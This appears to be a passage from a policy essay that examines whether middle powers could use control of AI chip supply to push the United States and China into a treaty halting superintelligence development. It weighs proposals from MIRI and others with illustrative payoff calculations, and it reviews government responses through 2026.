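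The United States and China would initially form the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other countries could join later if they had significant power or leverage over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can act quickly. The superpowers would still need other countries to cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country might catch up in a couple of years if both stopped.

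For a middle power, the agreement MIRI proposes would greatly reduce the danger that one state wins the AI race, but it might mean living under rules that two states control. MIRI recommends attracting reluctant countries with access to shared computing, and blocking chip exports to those that stay out. A country that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others could still seize or disable its equipment if it then tried to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the agreement would include a way to settle disputes. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have good reason to demand council seats before agreeing to help control the chip supply.

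Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and financial markets would suffer. They also say that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist, and offer a version that countries could adopt in stages.

### Trust or penalties

Which of the two designs would work better depends on why the superpowers are racing. Abraham and colleagues at RAND modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it can be sure the other is doing the same, because winning brings a high risk of war or loss of control.

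| What a superpower does | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 2 |

With these illustrative payoffs, each side does best to hold back if its rival does, so reliable inspections might be enough to stop the race. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 4, inspections would not help, because each side would still want to race. A penalty of 4 would reduce the 12 to 8, and holding back together would again be the better choice. A middle-power embargo could supply that penalty if it were severe enough and lasted.

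### Could the coalition survive American pressure?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht respects the middle-power treaty as an honest account of what stopping superintelligence would require, but he doubts it would work. He calls it an all-in strategy with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects. He also can't imagine any American government letting other countries dictate its AI policy, since refusing them would be popular at home.

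The United States could persuade members to leave the treaty one by one. Suppose the treaty's success would be worth 100 to a country, and that country's membership raises the chance of success from 15% to 20%. Staying in is then worth 5 to that country. If Washington offers it a trade deal worth 8, it leaves, and so may every other member in the same position, even though all of them would have preferred the treaty to succeed.

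The treaty's designers accept that the first version does not deal with this problem, and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving. A penalty worth 4 would be enough in this example, since defecting would then bring only 4. But heavy penalties would also make governments more reluctant to sign. The designers think the treaty would depend on whether leaders believed that even a safe superintelligence would leave their countries at the winner's mercy.

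The United States has already applied pressure over much smaller matters. When Britain announced a ban affecting technology companies in 2026, the US Embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Ian Bremmer, a political scientist writing on interest.co.nz, expects that the United States and China could undermine any new institution other powers tried to build, and he would rather strengthen existing ones. Leicht, in *What AI Summits Are For*, warns that a group that broke with the two superpowers could lose access to both American and Chinese AI.

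### Members with different interests

Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that middle powers are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Middle powers also depend on different things. Japan and Poland need American troops far more than India does. South Korea earns a great deal from selling memory for AI chips, so an embargo would cost it far more than it would cost Italy.

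The economist Danny Quah argues that middle powers respond to the same incentives as great powers, and will stop supporting international order when doing so no longer benefits them. He puts more hope in smaller states, which suffer most from disorder. But small states would add little to the share of world GDP held by the treaty's members, and few of them supply anything the AI industry needs.

One reply is that middle powers could seek narrower agreements. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, recommends coalitions on single issues among partners with enough in common. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, takes up this advice in his paper. South Korea and the Netherlands might never join an embargo on American AI, but they could agree to make guaranteed access to frontier models a condition of all their supply deals. Such an agreement would be much easier to sign than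 an embargo and would give the partners practice at bargaining together, but it would not prevent a decisive advantage.

### Would a slowdown help China?

A common objection in Washington is that limits on AI would hurt the United States more than China, because the United States has more to lose. One of Leicht's arguments against a pause, according to the critical reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, is that AI is developing under fairly good conditions, with several competing developers and democracies in control of the chip supply chain, and that conditions might be worse when development resumed. Another concern is that a pause popular enough to pass would leave out export controls and so let China catch up. Critics answer that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data-centre construction would also ban chip exports to countries without comparable safety laws.

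In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States could slow its research and keep its lead because it has about nine times as much compute as China. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for running AI in its economy and armed forces. He adds that moving fast also causes delays, since safety failures and forced pauses have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

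This is a good answer for a slower race but only a partial one for MIRI's halt, which would remove much of a research lead's value. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from AEI, a conservative American think tank, argues that any slowdown would need matching restraint from China. Middle powers could help secure that restraint by withholding chips and equipment from both sides if either cheated.

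### Could pressure speed up the race?

A superpower that feared an embargo in two years would have a reason to stockpile chips, build its own factories sooner and try to finish the AI race before the embargo began. Forethought's plan for middle powers lists a related drawback, which is that drawing governments' attention to superintelligence could speed up its development.

The United States is already paying for chip plants at home, so it would reduce some of its dependence on foreign suppliers anyway. A superpower is most likely to prepare for a threat from middle powers if they announce it long before they can carry it out. A treaty that takes effect only after many countries have signed has this weakness, since a superpower could prepare while they sign. Quiet talks among the few chip suppliers would give less warning.

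A less confrontational approach is to help make verification possible. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have called for tools that would allow a deliberate slowdown. Singer says the science of verifying such a slowdown is at an early stage. Britain's AI Security Institute could work on this without threatening anyone, and an agreement between the superpowers would need the results.

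### Is it better to wait until governments wake up?

A government's leverage depends on whether it would use what it has. In *The Awareness Gap* (2025), Leicht complained that most middle powers barely noticed when the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. He doubted that any single event would get their attention and expected them to fall behind gradually.

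The suspension of access in June 2026 came closer to a wake-up call than he had predicted. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate. The British government is planning an AI taskforce modelled on the one that bought its Covid vaccines. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* urges the taskforce to concentrate on leverage.

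Usable leverage could therefore rise for a while, even as the leader replaces its suppliers. Suppose the damage from an embargo starts at 100 and halves every year, while the chance that governments would go through with it rises from 5% to 20%, then 40% and 50%. Their expected leverage, which is the damage multiplied by that chance, would be 5 now, 10 in each of the next two years, and about 6 in the third. Governments would gain leverage by waiting a year but lose it if they held out for complete agreement.

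Nobody can know when the middle powers' leverage will peak, and a sudden breakthrough could end it early. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so a coalition that started only at the peak would probably finish too late. This is a reason to prepare the treaty text and the inspections now, even if most governments aren't ready to sign.

### What governments have signed so far

No group of middle powers appears to have proposed a treaty like either of these. The main binding agreement on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU are among its signatories. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but exempts national defence and sets no limit on how capable a model may be. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, countries including the United States and China recognised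 that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they took on no obligations.

Middle powers have made smaller moves. In April 2026, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, but that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In May, Singapore and New Zealand signed what they called the world's first legally binding pact on supply-chain resilience. It covers food, fuel, medical products and construction materials, and the two countries promised not to shut each other out in a crisis (Taipei Times, 2026). A similar promise among chip suppliers to refuse separate deals under pressure would address the treaty's biggest weakness.

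The superpowers have agreed on even less. The Center for American Progress (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Leicht and Singer write that President Trump showed no interest, and China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering".

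China's refusal may be less firm than it sounded. Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) finds that official criticism focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei and others talk about China, and little on the slowdown itself. Chinese technology experts doubted his motives and whether a slowdown could work, but some influential policy advisers privately expressed interest. Bessent objected that China would not stop. Neither position rules out a deal that binds both countries equally, and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described AI as the top item on the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Rachman judged that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.
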